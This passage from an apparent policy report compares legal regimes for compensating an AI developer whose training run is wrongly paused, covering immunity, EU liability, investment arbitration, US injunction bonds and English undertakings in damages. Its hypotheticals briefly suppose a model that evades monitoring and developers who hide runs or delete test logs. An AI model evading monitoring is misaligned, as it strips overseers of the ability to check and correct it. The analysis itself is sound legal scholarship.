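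Later claimants have also lost when they argued that the FDA ignored its own policies. Speights and Solomons (2017), lawyers for a farm called Seaside, asked the Supreme Court to review a ruling that the immunity applied even though the FDA had failed to carry out a decision reasonably and follow its policies. Their petition gives the losing side's account, but it shows how far lower courts have extended the immunity beyond the grape case.

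### Claims against the European Union

The European Union (EU) has no equivalent immunity. Its treaties require it to compensate for damage its institutions cause, and businesses can sue it in its own courts. According to a ruling quoted by the procurement-law website Nordic Procurement Enforcement, the basic conditions are that the institution acted unlawfully, the damage is real, and the unlawful act caused it.

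The courts have made unlawfulness hard to prove where an institution has room for judgement. The Court of First Instance already required a "sufficiently serious breach" of a rule that protects individuals in *Lefebvre frères et soeurs v Commission of the European Communities* (1995), a claim by banana traders. The European Court of Justice restated the test in 2000, when it ruled against Bergaderm, a sun lotion maker. The company had gone into liquidation after the European Commission, the EU's executive, restricted a substance in its lotion that was suspected of causing cancer. Under the *Bergaderm* test, an institution with wide discretion pays only if it "manifestly and gravely" exceeded the limits of that discretion. If it had little or no discretion, breaking the rule may be enough.

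*Malagutti-Vezinhet* (2004) resembled a dispute about a false alarm. A French fruit company sued the Commission over a warning about its apples, sent through the EU system that national authorities use to alert one another to unsafe food. The Court of First Instance rejected the claim because the Commission had passed on a national authority's report, and that authority was responsible for establishing the danger. The court also held that public health takes precedence over economic interests, so a company must accept the commercial harm from a precautionary warning.

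González Vaqué, who was a Commission official when he wrote *La sentencia «Malagutti-Vezinhet»*, treats the case as a question of who is responsible for the information that the alert system circulates. An AI regime that collected reports from many countries would face the same question. If it could defend itself by showing that it had only relayed a report, the developer would have to seek compensation from whoever had sent it. That defence would be weaker for a pause, because the regime itself would order the halt.

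Victims of bad procedure can recover slightly more under European law. In 2001 the Commission blocked a merger between two French electrical companies, Schneider and Legrand. A court annulled the decision the next year, partly because the Commission had not given Schneider a proper chance to answer one of its objections. Schneider, which had already bought the Legrand shares, sold them at a loss. In 2007 the Court of First Instance ordered the Commission to pay part of that loss, a ruling that Poto, in *Schneider Electric SA v. Commission*, defends as consistent with precedent. Two years later the higher court cut the award to the cost of taking part in the reopened merger review, because Schneider had chosen to sell when it did. A developer that abandoned a halted run before the review ended could expect to be refused compensation for the same reason.

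### Claims by foreign investors

Many states have signed investment treaties with each other, in which they usually promise not to expropriate a foreign company's investment without compensation and to treat it fairly. If the host state breaks its promise, the company can take its claim to arbitrators instead of the state's own courts. Only foreign investors can use these treaties, so Anthropic, an American company, could not have used one against the American government when it suspended Fable 5 and Mythos 5.

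Two claims against Canada under the North American Free Trade Agreement (NAFTA) had opposite results. Ethyl, an American company, made a manganese-based petrol additive called MMT. In 1997 Canada banned imports of MMT and trade in it between provinces, citing health risks and damage to cars' pollution controls. Ethyl claimed $251 million. In 1998, after a separate panel found that the ban broke an agreement on trade within Canada, the government withdrew it, paid Ethyl about $13 million and acknowledged that current science did not show MMT to be harmful. The NAFTA arbitrators had agreed to hear the case but never ruled on whether Canada had to pay.

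Chemtura, another American company, sold seed treatments containing the insecticide lindane. Canada's pesticide regulator reviewed lindane and ended the products' registrations. Chemtura complained that the review had been unfair and had destroyed its business. In 2010 the arbitrators rejected every claim and ordered Chemtura to pay the costs of the arbitration and half of Canada's legal costs. They found that lindane made up only a small part of the Canadian subsidiary's sales, so Canada had not deprived the company of its investment. They also found that Canada had in any case acted within its ordinary power to protect health and the environment, and said it was not their job to second-guess a specialised agency's science.

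A pause ordered under an AI treaty would probably resemble Chemtura's case more than Ethyl's. A 30-day halt leaves the investment intact, and the state could show that it was carrying out an international commitment, as Canada did with lindane. Ethyl's case becomes the better comparison if a government has little evidence, aims its order at a foreign competitor or breaks its own law. But Ethyl's settlement set no legal precedent, and the company recovered only about 5 per cent of what it had claimed. Canada also meant both bans to last, and a temporary order gives arbitrators even less reason to find an expropriation. The agreement that replaced NAFTA in 2020 no longer allows such claims between the United States and Canada.

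### When an international body gives the order

The Lake Tahoe landowners could sue the agency that stopped them, even though two states had created it by agreement, but a developer halted by an international agency might not be able to. States usually give the organisations they create immunity from national courts, so that no single member can control them through its judges. A 1946 convention protects the United Nations (UN) from every form of legal process unless it waives its immunity. The convention also requires the UN to provide another way to settle private claims, but this duty is hard to enforce. After peacekeepers brought cholera to Haiti in 2010, the UN refused to consider the victims' claims, saying that this would require reviewing political and policy matters. An American appeals court upheld the dismissal of their lawsuit in 2016.

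Not every international organisation has complete immunity from lawsuits. In a 2019 case about a power plant in India, the US Supreme Court held that the International Finance Corporation, the World Bank's lender to businesses, had only the immunity of a foreign government. Foreign governments can be sued over their commercial activities, but halting a training run is an act of regulation, so the ruling would do little to help a developer. Since 1999, the European Court of Human Rights has considered in immunity cases whether claimants have a reasonable alternative to the courts, but it has not always required one.

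The developer could instead sue the national government that enforced the order, but it would face the obstacles already described, and the government would also argue that it had no choice. In 1993 Ireland seized an airliner to enforce UN sanctions on Yugoslavia. Bosphorus, a Turkish charter company, had leased the aircraft from Yugoslavia's national airline. Bosphorus had done nothing wrong, and it lost the use of the aircraft for most of the lease. In 2005 the European Court of Human Rights found no violation of the company's property rights, because Ireland had been carrying out its legal obligations under European Community law.

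The draft treaties give developers no standing, so a developer whose training was wrongly paused could only ask its government to raise the matter with the agency or to cover the loss. Governments have sometimes paid companies voluntarily after food scares, but a company can't sue for a voluntary payment.

### Should the loss stay with the developer?

The judges who left losses with businesses largely wanted to protect officials' freedom to act. Stevens warned that if every regulation that lowered property values required payment, regulation would become "a luxury few governments could afford", and that officials who had to pay for a temporary ban might rush their work or give up such bans altogether. The argument applies especially to provisional pauses, which are meant to take effect before there is proof. However, these are predictions about how officials behave, and Stapleton gave no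 example of an official who had held back for fear of a lawsuit.

Defenders of this default also argue that a company that enters a dangerous industry accepts the risk of regulation. It can charge higher prices or warn its investors, as Anthropic did in its prospectus. The Supreme Court went further in an 1887 case about a Kansas brewery, holding that a state need not compensate owners when it stops them from using their property to injure the community, because they never had a right to cause the injury.

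The brewery argument is much weaker for an unconfirmed pause, since nobody has shown that the run would have injured anyone. A developer can plan for a pause power, but hardly for a rival's faulty test. Everyone gains from a regime that checks suspicious runs, including the rivals that keep training while the halted company pays for its idle chips. Rehnquist condemned this kind of unfairness in *First English*.

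In the church's case, Johnson answered that complaint by pointing out that the ban on building covered every camp in the flood zone, so each owner gave up something and gained protection from the others' debris. Developers would be in a similar position if the regime halted them all at once, or if each was about equally likely to be halted over the years. But if the regime mostly halted the few companies that tested their models thoroughly and reported what they found, those companies would bear the losses from a policy that protects everyone.

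Roth's dissent in the grape case suggests a compromise in which the government would pay when its staff botched a technical procedure, but not when an official made a hard decision on sound evidence. That would help a developer whose training was halted because of a badly run official test, but not one halted on evidence that was carefully gathered but wrong. Stevens thought legislators, not judges, should make a change as large as paying for every temporary ban. By the same reasoning, the states negotiating an AI agreement would decide whether to pay for reasonable mistakes.

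## How does an injunction bond make the requester pay?

When one company asks an American federal court to stop another's business before trial, it usually has to post an injunction bond, which guarantees payment if the order turns out to be a mistake. A preliminary injunction is a court order to do or stop doing something, issued before the judge decides the case. If the restrained company wins the case, it can collect its losses from the bond without proving that the requester was careless or that the judge made an error. It can rarely collect more than the bond, though, and judges often set bonds far below the loss the restrained company predicts.

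### From the request to the payment

Under Rule 65(c) of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure, a judge may issue a preliminary injunction only if the requester "gives security" in an amount the judge considers proper. The same applies to a temporary restraining order, an emergency order that lasts until the judge can hold a fuller hearing. The requester must file a motion showing that it will probably win the case and that waiting for the trial would cause it harm that money could not repair. The judge decides quickly and on incomplete evidence. In *The Risk of a Preliminary Answer*, Crouch (2026) describes this as relief "granted on a forecast of the merits".

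The party facing the order then has to estimate what it would lose. In 2001 a California court set a bond of only $100,000 in a case brought by the sunglasses maker Oakley. The defendants had asked for $5 million and $10 million but gave no evidence for either figure. A Texas court relied on that ruling in *Tinnus v. Telebrands* (2015), a patent dispute over water-balloon fillers.

Once the judge sets the amount, the requester can post the bond or withdraw its request. When the U.S. District Court for the District of New Jersey (2025) barred companies from selling a generic version of a patented product, it made the order "contingent" on the patent owner posting a bond.

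According to Crouch, requesters usually buy the bond from a surety, a company that promises to pay up to the stated amount, instead of depositing cash with the court. The surety charges a yearly premium, a small percentage of that amount, and often asks for collateral on a large bond. If the restrained party later wins, it files a motion in the same court, without starting a new lawsuit, and proves its losses. The surety pays, so the restrained party gets its money even if the requester has gone bankrupt. The requester must reimburse the surety.

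The federal government doesn't have to post a bond. The Justice Department's *Civil Resource Manual 214 Injunctions* tells its lawyers that no court can require security from the United States, its officers or its agencies. An American regulator that asked a court to halt a training run would have no money at stake under Rule 65(c). The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2025), however, describes a presidential memorandum telling agencies to demand bonds from people who seek injunctions against the government. The Commerce Department suspended Fable 5 without needing a judge, so no one could ask it for a bond.

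### What "wrongfully enjoined" means

A restrained party can collect on the bond only if it was "wrongfully enjoined". Thompson (1994), writing for the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, defined such a party in *Nintendo of America, Inc. v. Lewis Galoob Toys, Inc* as one that "had the right all along to do what it was enjoined from doing". This test depends on the outcome of the case. Scirica (2003), in *Sprint Communications Company L.P. v. CAT Communications International, Inc*, explained that a court can lift an injunction without implying that the first judge was wrong to grant it on the evidence then available.

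The developer in the earlier hypothetical could therefore collect from a rival laboratory even if the rival had sent its test logs honestly and made a reasonable mistake. The rival would have to pay even though a judge made the decision, whereas the Chilean fruit growers' claim failed because the commissioner had made the decision.

A lawsuit ends with a winner, but a safety review may be inconclusive. The party that asks for an injunction normally has the burden of proof at trial. If it fails to prove its case, the restrained party wins and is treated as having had the right to act all along, even if some doubt remains. The draft AI treaties put the burden on the developer instead. A regime that adopted bonds would have to decide whether the requester pays after an inconclusive review.

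Requesters sometimes drop a case before a court decides it. Scirica wrote that a restrained party must generally wait for a final judgment before collecting, but other courts have been more willing to allow payment earlier. In *U.S. D.I.D. Corp. v. Windstream Communications, Inc* (2014), as summarised by Justia, a company won a temporary restraining order, failed to get a preliminary injunction and then withdrew its suit. The appeals court held that the other side could still claim on the security if a judge found it had been wrongfully restrained.

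A pause regime would need a similar rule, or a requester could avoid paying by withdrawing its report as soon as the evidence began to look weak. It would also need a rule for settlements like the one that ended the suspension of Fable 5.

### The Game Genie

In the case where Thompson gave his definition, the enjoined company collected the full bond. In May 1990 the toy company Galoob announced the Game Genie, a device that let players alter Nintendo's video games, for example by making a character immortal. Galoob immediately received orders for more than 550,000. A month later Nintendo obtained a preliminary injunction on the ground that the device infringed its copyrights. The judge first set the bond at $100,000, then raised it to $5 million and finally to $15 million. Nintendo objected to each increase but paid for it. Galoob won the trial a year later, and the judge lifted the injunction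 and awarded it the whole $15 million.

To estimate Galoob's lost sales, the judge used a similar product, a joystick that Nintendo had sold to one in ten owners of its console. About 30 million Americans would own the console by the end of 1991, and Nintendo expected to sell four million more in 1992, so he estimated that Galoob would have sold 3.4 million Game Genies without the injunction. He subtracted the one million that Galoob sold after the injunction ended and the 800,000 it expected to sell the next year, which left 1.6 million lost sales. At a wholesale price of $34.28 and a profit margin of 27.6 per cent, the lost profit came to $15.1 million. Interest and the cost of stopping and restarting production brought the total to about $15.9 million, so even this bond fell some $930,000 short.

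Nintendo argued that the injunction had only delayed sales, because customers had waited a year and then bought the device. The trial judge said that this "defies common sense", and Thompson agreed. A developer claiming for a late model would face the same argument with weaker evidence. Galoob had a finished product, a stack of orders and a comparable joystick, whereas a half-trained model has no orders and nobody knows how good it would have been.

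Thompson also held that a wrongfully enjoined party should recover its proven losses, up to the amount of the bond, unless the requester shows a good reason to deny them. He thought this rule would discourage requests for injunctions on weak grounds. Nintendo said that it had acted in good faith, but Thompson replied that every litigant is supposed to do so and that the payment was compensation, not punishment. Nintendo also complained that Galoob had raised new defences at trial. Thompson accepted that this might matter if Galoob had deceived the court, and mentioned an earlier case in which a defendant got nothing because it had held back a report that would probably have prevented the injunction. By the same reasoning, a developer that hid test results that would have cleared its model on the first day should not be compensated for the weeks that followed.

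### Why recovery stops at the bond

A party that wins may still recover only a fraction of its losses, because its claim depends on the bond. In *W.R. Grace & Co. v. Local Union 759* (1983), a labour case, the U.S. Supreme Court wrote that a party injured by a mistaken injunction "has no action for damages in the absence of a bond". Crouch traces the rule to an 1882 decision. The main exception is malicious prosecution, a separate claim that requires proof of much worse conduct than being wrong.

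In the dispute that Scirica decided, Sprint, a long-distance telephone company, complained that customers of CAT, a small local company, were making calls on Sprint's network without paying. In May 2000 a judge ordered CAT to block the calls and required a $250,000 bond from Sprint. CAT had said that blocking would be expensive but submitted no evidence. In New Jersey, the company that owned the lines charged CAT $10.55 to block each customer and $12.41 a month for each line. By November 2001 CAT put the charges at more than $2.7 million.

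A new judge lifted the injunction in 2002 and raised the bond to $4.95 million to cover the charges. Scirica's court reversed the increase because Sprint had accepted the injunction believing that it could lose at most $250,000, and a judge could not raise that limit afterwards. CAT could have pressed for a larger bond at the start, but it withdrew its early challenges and then waited almost eighteen months. Even if CAT won the case, it could recover only about 5 per cent of its claimed losses.

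Judges can still increase a bond while an injunction is in force, as happened in Nintendo's case. The requester can then either pay for the larger bond or give up the order. Scirica objected only to an increase that came too late for the requester to make that choice.

Two February 2026 rulings from Illinois show how the rule works in small cases. Both involved Amazon sellers and temporary restraining orders backed by $10,000 bonds. *Court Awards Full TRO Bond to Wrongfully Enjoined Defendants* (Donoghue, 2026) describes the first, in which a Chinese cosmetics company accused the sellers of copying pictures on its packaging and later dropped the case. The judge awarded the sellers the full $10,000 but refused their request for more. They argued that the company had lied to obtain the order, but their main evidence was their own lawyer's reading of data from a website.

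In the second case, which Donoghue's blog, Chicago IP Litigation, reported, a tool seller claimed $94,058.78 after an order froze its account for 110 days. The judge agreed the seller was entitled to compensation but awarded nothing, because the seller's accountant had relied on vague categories of cost and unspecified "internal records". She gave the seller two weeks to submit better evidence. Even if the seller had proved every dollar, the bond would have covered only about 11 per cent of the claim.

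Other courts have insisted on proof of the amount. In a 2021 ruling published by FindLaw, the Ninth Circuit applied Thompson's definition, found an injunction wrongful and sent the case back for more evidence on the loss. A halted developer would need the same kind of proof for the share of its chips that it moved to other work.

### When a judge requires no bond

If a wrongly restrained party can recover no more than the bond, it recovers nothing when the judge sets the bond at zero. For example, Otsuka, which sells the drug Nuedexta, sued the drug company Hetero for patent infringement over a generic version that Hetero wanted to sell. In July 2025 a federal judge in Delaware barred Hetero from selling its version and required no bond from Otsuka. He considered Hetero's possible losses "speculative at best" and feared that a bond of several million dollars would have "a chilling effect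 on access to justice".

Bryson and Dyk (2026), in *Otsuka America Pharmaceutical, Inc. v. Hetero Labs Limited*, disagreed about the patent but agreed that the trial judge was wrong to waive the bond. Their court, the Federal Circuit, hears patent appeals from the whole country, but on bonds it follows the law of the region where the case began. This case began in Delaware, so the court followed the Third Circuit, which almost always requires a bond. The Third Circuit allows exceptions when the restrained party cannot lose money, in some public-interest suits, and when a bond would cause the requester hardship. The trial judge had used the hardship exception, which the Third Circuit had described as applying at least in non-commercial cases. Bryson pointed out that selling a drug is plainly commercial, and that the Third Circuit had never excused a bond where an injunction stopped a business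 from making money.

Bryson answered the worry about cost by saying that the trial judge could consider how little time the patent had left when setting the amount, and that Delaware's local rules let the court add reasonable bond premiums to the costs that the parties recover at the end of a case. When the ruling came on 1 July 2026, the patent was due to expire on 13 August, and Hetero had already spent almost a year off the market without security. The National Law Review's *Federal Circuit Affirms Nuedexta® Injunction but Vacates Zero-Dollar Bond* (2026) described how to treat that year as an open question for the trial judge. Scirica's reasoning suggests that the question is difficult because Otsuka had never agreed to a price for those months.

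The patent dispute depended on whether to weigh the drug's two ingredients with or without the salts that carry them. Hetero's capsules fell inside the patent by one method and just outside it by the other. Dyk preferred the second method and would have lifted the injunction. If one more judge had agreed with him, Hetero would have lost most of a year's sales to a wrongful injunction, with no bond to claim on.

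A developer's lost lead over its rivals is at least as speculative as Hetero's lost sales. Under the Delaware judge's approach, the largest part of the developer's loss would be the easiest to ignore. But a loss that is hard to measure may still be large, and a rough estimate seems fairer than awarding nothing.

### How large should the bond be?

Bond amounts vary widely. In 2006 a court halted sales of a generic version of the blood thinner Plavix and set the bond at $400 million, according to Crouch, which was a tenth of what the generic company had asked for. The bond in the Oakley case was 1 or 2 per cent of the amounts requested, while Nintendo's covered about 94 per cent of the loss that the judge later found. The amounts differ partly because some appeals courts let judges set the bond at zero, which the Third Circuit almost never allows, and partly because the evidence differs. A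 bond far below the amount requested may sometimes be sensible, because a restrained company has an incentive to ask for too much.

In the standard example, a 30-day halt causes a net loss of $72 million. If the regime had required a $20 million bond, the requester would pay $20 million and the developer would bear the other $52 million. If the bond were $100 million, the developer would collect only $72 million, because it can recover only the losses it proves.

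The developer loses $2.4 million a day in this example, so the $20 million bond covers a little over eight days. If the review took 60 days instead of 30, the net loss would double to $144 million and the same bond would leave $124 million unpaid. A regime could avoid this by setting a daily amount and requiring more security before each extension. The requester would then know at every stage how much it could lose. The regime would still have to set the first amount before anyone knew how much other work the developer could find for its chips, and the developer would have an incentive to predict that it would find very little.

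### What would carry over to a pause regime

A pause regime could copy several features of the bond. The money is available from the start, so the developer doesn't have to chase a requester that may be insolvent or abroad by the time the review ends. The requester knows the maximum it can lose before it commits. The developer can claim in the existing proceedings without proving fault, so the reviewers wouldn't have to investigate what the requester knew.

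Bonds work best when the requester is a rival laboratory. Nintendo and Otsuka asked for injunctions to protect their own sales, and a laboratory that reports a competitor may also gain from the halt. Such a company can afford a surety, and the risk of losing $20 million would give it a reason to check its test software before sending the logs.

However, a court order stops only what the requester wants stopped. If Nintendo had refused to pay for the larger bond, the injunction would have ended and Nintendo would have borne most of the consequences. If a requester sent convincing evidence that a model was dangerous but refused to post a bond, the regime would have to halt the training run anyway, because the public would bear the risk of letting it continue. The developer would then have no bond to claim on.

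Judges also use a much higher threshold than a cautious regime would. They issue injunctions when the requester will probably win, so most bonds should never pay out. Under the invented figures used earlier, a very cautious regime might halt ninety-nine safe runs for every dangerous one. If a hundred requesters each posted $20 million, about ninety-nine of them could lose their money, nearly $2 billion in total, even though the regime was meant to encourage all of those requests.

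The requester also has less control over a pause than over an injunction. A company that wins an injunction and later doubts its case can ask the judge to lift it. Under the draft treaties, the agency decides when a pause ends, and could keep a training run halted for months after the requester had withdrawn its report. Charging the requester for those months would be hard to justify.

Many requesters could not or would not post a bond. A state can refuse to post one, as the United States does in its own courts. An employee who reports a dangerous test result gains nothing from the halt and probably owns nothing that a surety would accept as collateral for $20 million. Even at an assumed premium of 1 per cent, the bond would cost the employee $200,000 a year. The regime could excuse employees, as some American courts excuse plaintiffs who sue in the public interest, but the developer would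 then go unpaid. An anonymous source, like the caller who warned of poisoned Chilean fruit, cannot sign a bond without giving up anonymity.

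## How does an undertaking in damages work, and why are public authorities excused?

In England, a company that asks for an interim injunction usually gives an undertaking in damages instead of posting a bond. This is a promise to the court to pay for the loss the injunction causes if the court later decides that the company should. The promise names no sum, so the company's liability has no automatic ceiling, whereas a party that obtains an injunction in the United States can rarely lose more than its bond. Public authorities that enforce the law seldom have to give the undertaking. A business can therefore be fully compensated for a mistaken injunction if a company asked for it, but get nothing if a public authority did.

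### A promise to the court

The requester makes its promise to the court, not to its opponent, so the restrained party cannot sue on it like a contract and must ask the court to enforce it. The court may refuse, for example because the restrained party behaved badly. Lord Mance (2013), in *The Financial Services Authority (a company limited by guarantee) v Sinaloa Gold*, explained for the UK Supreme Court that judges ordinarily order an inquiry into damages when they find they should not have frozen someone's assets, even if the requester was not at fault. At the inquiry, the restrained party must prove that the injunction caused its loss and how large the loss was.

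The trial usually settles whether the injunction was a mistake. Mance thought a court unlikely to enforce the undertaking if a judge had granted the injunction on inadequate evidence but the defendant turned out to have broken the law. On that view, a developer halted on a rumour would probably get nothing if its model did evade monitoring. Conversely, the legal scholar Adrian Zuckerman, whom Mance cites, pointed out that a defendant can win at trial despite having been hiding money when the court froze its accounts. Similarly, reviewers might clear a model whose developer was deleting test logs on the day of the pause.

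English courts can also protect bystanders, whereas the American bond covers only the parties to the case. In 1981 a claimant asked to freeze cargo aboard a ship in the port of Barry, and the judge made the claimant promise to cover any income the port authority lost as a result. A cloud company might ask for the same protection if a customer stopped paying it because of a training pause.

A requester can also give an undertaking without any injunction. 4-5 Gray's Inn Square, a group of barristers, describes a 2025 patent dispute in which the drug company Glenmark agreed to delay a launch until the day of the hearing in return for AstraZeneca's undertaking. A developer that trusted the promise might agree to a short pause on the same terms, so the regime would not need to order one.

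### How the promise affects the decision to halt

Lord Diplock (1975), in *American Cyanamid Co v Ethicon Ltd*, set out the steps that English judges still follow when deciding whether to grant an interim injunction. Cyanamid held a patent on artificial surgical stitches and wanted to stop Ethicon from launching a rival product. The Court of Appeal had refused an injunction because Cyanamid had not shown that it would probably win. The House of Lords, then Britain's highest court, rejected that test and held that a requester only has to show that there is a serious question to be tried.

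The judge then asks whether money could compensate the requester if it waited for the trial and won. If so, and the other side could pay, the judge should normally refuse the injunction. If money couldn't compensate the requester, the judge asks whether the undertaking would compensate the restrained party if that party won, and whether the requester could afford to pay. If so, the possible harm to the restrained party is no reason to refuse. If there is doubt about either remedy, the judge weighs the wider consequences, which Diplock called the "balance of convenience".

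An English judge can therefore halt a business without deciding who is probably right, because the undertaking protects the business if the judge is wrong. A provisional pause resembles this procedure more than the American one, since a cautious regime would also act on dangers that are possible but not probable. Diplock also noted that interrupting an established business does more harm than delaying one that has not started. Similarly, halting a training run in its second month would cost the developer more than blocking it the day before it was due to start, though saved checkpoints would reduce the difference.

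In *National Commercial Bank Jamaica Ltd v. Olint Corp Ltd*, Lord Hoffmann (2009) reduced these steps to a single principle, that a court should take the course likely to cause "the least irremediable prejudice". Writing for the Privy Council, which hears final appeals from some Commonwealth countries, he said judges should consider how likely each side is to win, how far money could repair each side's loss and whether each could pay. The case began when a Jamaican bank wanted to close the accounts of a company serving an investment club that the press suspected of being a pyramid scheme, and the company sought an injunction to keep them open. The company lost because it had no arguable case, but Hoffmann added that it might not have been able to honour its undertaking. He also said that anyone seeking an injunction should nearly always warn the other side, even if only by telephone.

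Under Hoffmann's principle, compensation makes a pause easier to justify. The $72 million net loss in the standard example can be repaired by compensation, but the harm from a dangerous model may be irreparable. Without compensation, the developer's loss is also irreparable and counts against the pause. Compensation matters most when the suspected danger is moderate, such as the risk that a model would help criminals break into company networks.

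### Rebuilding sales that never happened

The promise is open-ended, so its value depends on how courts calculate loss. In *Les Laboratoires Servier & Anor v Apotex Inc & Ors*, Mr Justice Norris (2008) had to estimate what Apotex, a generic drug maker, would have earned if it had not been kept out of the market. Servier sold the blood-pressure drug perindopril for about £11 a pack. Its original patent had expired, but it held another on a particular form of the drug. Apotex thought this patent invalid and began selling a cheaper version in Britain in late July 2006. In six days it sold 529,751 packs at an average of £7.79. In early August, Servier obtained an injunction and gave the usual undertaking. Eleven months later, another judge held the patent invalid and lifted the injunction.

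Servier said Apotex had lost only £400,000, while Apotex claimed up to £27 million. Servier argued that without the injunction, the competition among generic sellers and the fall in prices that followed July 2007 would have happened eleven months earlier. Norris disagreed. In August 2006 the European Patent Office had just upheld the patent, so few companies would have risked selling a generic version and having to pay Servier far more than they could earn. Apotex also already had customers. By July 2007 a court had struck the patent down, and Apotex had to compete with sellers who started on the same day.

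Norris was certain that Apotex would have made a profit, but the amount depended on what Servier would have done. He considered it twice as likely that Servier would have fought Apotex alone, through secret discounts, as that it would have supplied other generic sellers and permanently lowered prices. Servier's manager testified that the company would have supplied the others. Norris accepted that the manager was honest but did not rely on his account, because the manager had never had to make that decision and supplying the others looked like "commercial suicide".

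For the contest between two companies, Norris assumed that 800,000 packs were sold each month, that Apotex sold half of them, and that it charged £6.50 a pack. An expert's calculation on these assumptions gave a lost profit of £23.4 million, which Norris reduced to £22.5 million after comparing it with Servier's own sales. The check was loose, because it compared a profit with a figure for gross sales. If Servier had supplied the other sellers, Apotex would have had about 28 per cent of the market at £4.47 a pack, and its lost profit would have been £7.9 million. He then weighted the two figures:

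(67% × £22.5 million) + (33% × £7.9 million) = £17.7 million

He rounded this down to £17.5 million, to underline that nobody could be precise about so many uncertain quantities.

Norris resolved several doubts in Apotex's favour. Servier had obtained the injunction by arguing that Apotex's loss would be easier to calculate than its own, so Norris would not let it complain afterwards that the calculation was difficult. Servier had also refused to produce sales records that could have tested Apotex's estimate of its market share. A rival laboratory would hold similar evidence about its own progress, and a tribunal could assume the worst if the rival withheld it.

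The award did not take away what Servier had gained. Servier accepted that its profits on the drug during the injunction were significantly higher than the most it could be ordered to pay. Norris suggested that a court might one day order a requester to hand over such a gain, but Apotex had not asked for that. A rival that won customers worth $500 million during a mistaken pause could likewise pay the developer $72 million and keep the rest.

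### The dispute over the Canadian factory

The case continued after Norris's award. Apotex would have made the drug in Canada, where a court held in July 2008 that Apotex had infringed a separate, valid Servier patent. Servier argued that a company could not claim profits from goods that were illegal to make. Norris refused to consider the argument because Servier had raised it too late, but the Court of Appeal let Servier make it. In 2011 another judge agreed with Servier and ordered Apotex to repay the £17.5 million with interest. The Court of Appeal reversed that decision in 2012.

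Lord Sumption (2014), in *Les Laboratoires Servier and another v Apotex Inc and others*, upheld Apotex's right to claim. He reasoned that courts refuse to help claimants who rely on a crime or on conduct that similarly offends the public interest, such as fraud or breaking a protective rule that carries penalties, but that patent infringement wrongs only the patent's owner. Apotex had already agreed to deduct whatever damages it owed in Canada, and Sumption saw no reason to deny it the rest of its claim.

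A halted developer may well have broken some other law. On Sumption's reasoning, if it had trained its model on pirated books, it would keep its claim, less what it owed the copyright holders. If it had hidden the run from a regulator with power to fine it, it might lose the whole claim. That loss is less certain now, because the Supreme Court decided in *Patel v Mirza* (2016) that judges should weigh the policies at stake instead of applying a strict rule.

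### Calculating the loss from a halted run

Norris's method would let a developer claim for a late model without proving exactly what the delay had cost. In the earlier example of a late model, a month's delay cost the developer about $85 million if the revenue only arrived later and $1 billion if it was lost for good. If a tribunal thought delayed revenue twice as likely as lost revenue and used Norris's percentages, it would award about $387 million, more than five times the net loss in the standard example. If it put the chance of losing the month's revenue for good at 10 per cent, it would award about $177 million, and the less likely outcome would still supply most of the award.

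A requester can hardly predict its exposure when changing one disputed percentage adds $210 million to it. Judges can also differ widely on the loss, as they did in the Cayman Islands case of Fenris, a company that had about £2.3 million frozen by court order. According to the Privy Council (2022), a judge accepted that Fenris would have invested the money in funds like those it already knew, and awarded it about €5.35 million. An appeal court cut the sum to about €558,000. Naylor, a lawyer who wrote about the later Privy Council ruling, reports that courts will generally assess such losses as they would for a broken contract. That clarifies the legal rule, but the developer must still persuade a tribunal of what would have happened without the pause.

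### Why public authorities are excused

Servier could weigh the risk of paying Apotex against the profits it hoped to protect, but a regulator has no such profits. In *Hoffmann-La Roche v Secretary of State for Trade and Industry* (1975), the British government had set maximum prices for tranquillisers after an official report on the drug company's monopoly. The company claimed that the report was unfair and the price order invalid, and the government asked for an injunction to make the company obey the order while the case was decided. Most of the judges in the House of Lords excused the government from giving an undertaking.

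The ruling ended an old practice that had exempted the Crown in every case. If the government sues over its own property or contracts, it must now promise to pay like anybody else. When it enforces the law, Lord Diplock argued, it has a duty to the public to act, and any compensation would come from taxpayers who had no part in the case. Lord Wilberforce dissented, noting that the government bought the tranquillisers through the National Health Service, so if the price order proved invalid, it would have kept savings made at the company's expense.

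In *Kirklees Metropolitan Borough Council v Wickes Building Supplies* (1993), a local council was trying to stop a hardware chain from opening on Sundays. The House of Lords extended the exemption to local councils. Lord Goff reasoned that the exemption depends on the function an authority performs, not on whether it belongs to the Crown.

Mance's case concerned whether the exemption covers losses to outsiders. In December 2010 the Financial Services Authority (FSA), then Britain's financial regulator, obtained a court order freezing the assets of Sinaloa Gold, which it accused of promoting shares without authorisation. Sinaloa Gold had six accounts at Barclays. The order stated that the FSA gave no undertaking in damages, but in another clause the FSA promised to pay for losses that the order caused to outsiders. The FSA asked the court to remove that promise, and Barclays objected. The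 five judges unanimously ruled for the FSA.

Mance contrasted a private claimant, which chooses to risk its own assets in its own interest, with a public authority, which often has a duty to act and can spend only the money assigned to it. English law gives no general right to compensation for official mistakes, and a court's later decision to lift an injunction does not show that the authority was wrong to seek it. Mance also noted that investors could not have sued the FSA for failing to stop an unlawful scheme. If an authority had to compensate people for acting too soon but was not liable for delay, it would have a financial reason to wait.

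Barclays replied that the 1975 ruling concerned a company openly defying an apparently valid order, while the bank was an innocent outsider. It also relied on Zuckerman's argument that an undertaking encourages officials to take more care before they interfere with someone's liberty. Mance accepted part of this. Some judges had excused authorities because their cases looked strong, but he rejected that reason because an undertaking exists for the cases that fail. An authority with a strong case also has little reason to fear giving one. But he saw no difference between an innocent bystander and a defendant who turns out to have done nothing wrong, and he would not routinely make the authority compensate either of them.

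The ruling gives only limited support to the claim that liability would deter regulators. Mance described a choice between excusing authorities because of that risk and expecting them to back their actions with public money. The House of Lords made that choice in 1975, and Barclays did not ask the court to reverse it. Mance gave no example of a regulator that had held back for fear of an undertaking. Woods (2013), in *Case Comment*, noted that the decision reassures public authorities but leaves banks with less protection.

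The exemption has limits. The FSA still had to cover the reasonable costs that outsiders incurred in obeying the order, because such costs are modest and specific. A judge can require a full undertaking if the circumstances justify one, and Mance expected anyone who feared a loss to come forward and ask. In one case the Attorney General sued to recover a charity's property, and the judge made the charity's receiver give an undertaking payable from the charity's funds. In another, the customs service tried to stop the sale of a business to protect its tax claim, and the judge required an undertaking because the facts were unusual. An authority can also be liable if it acts maliciously or violates human rights.

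### Where an AI authority, a state and a rival would stand

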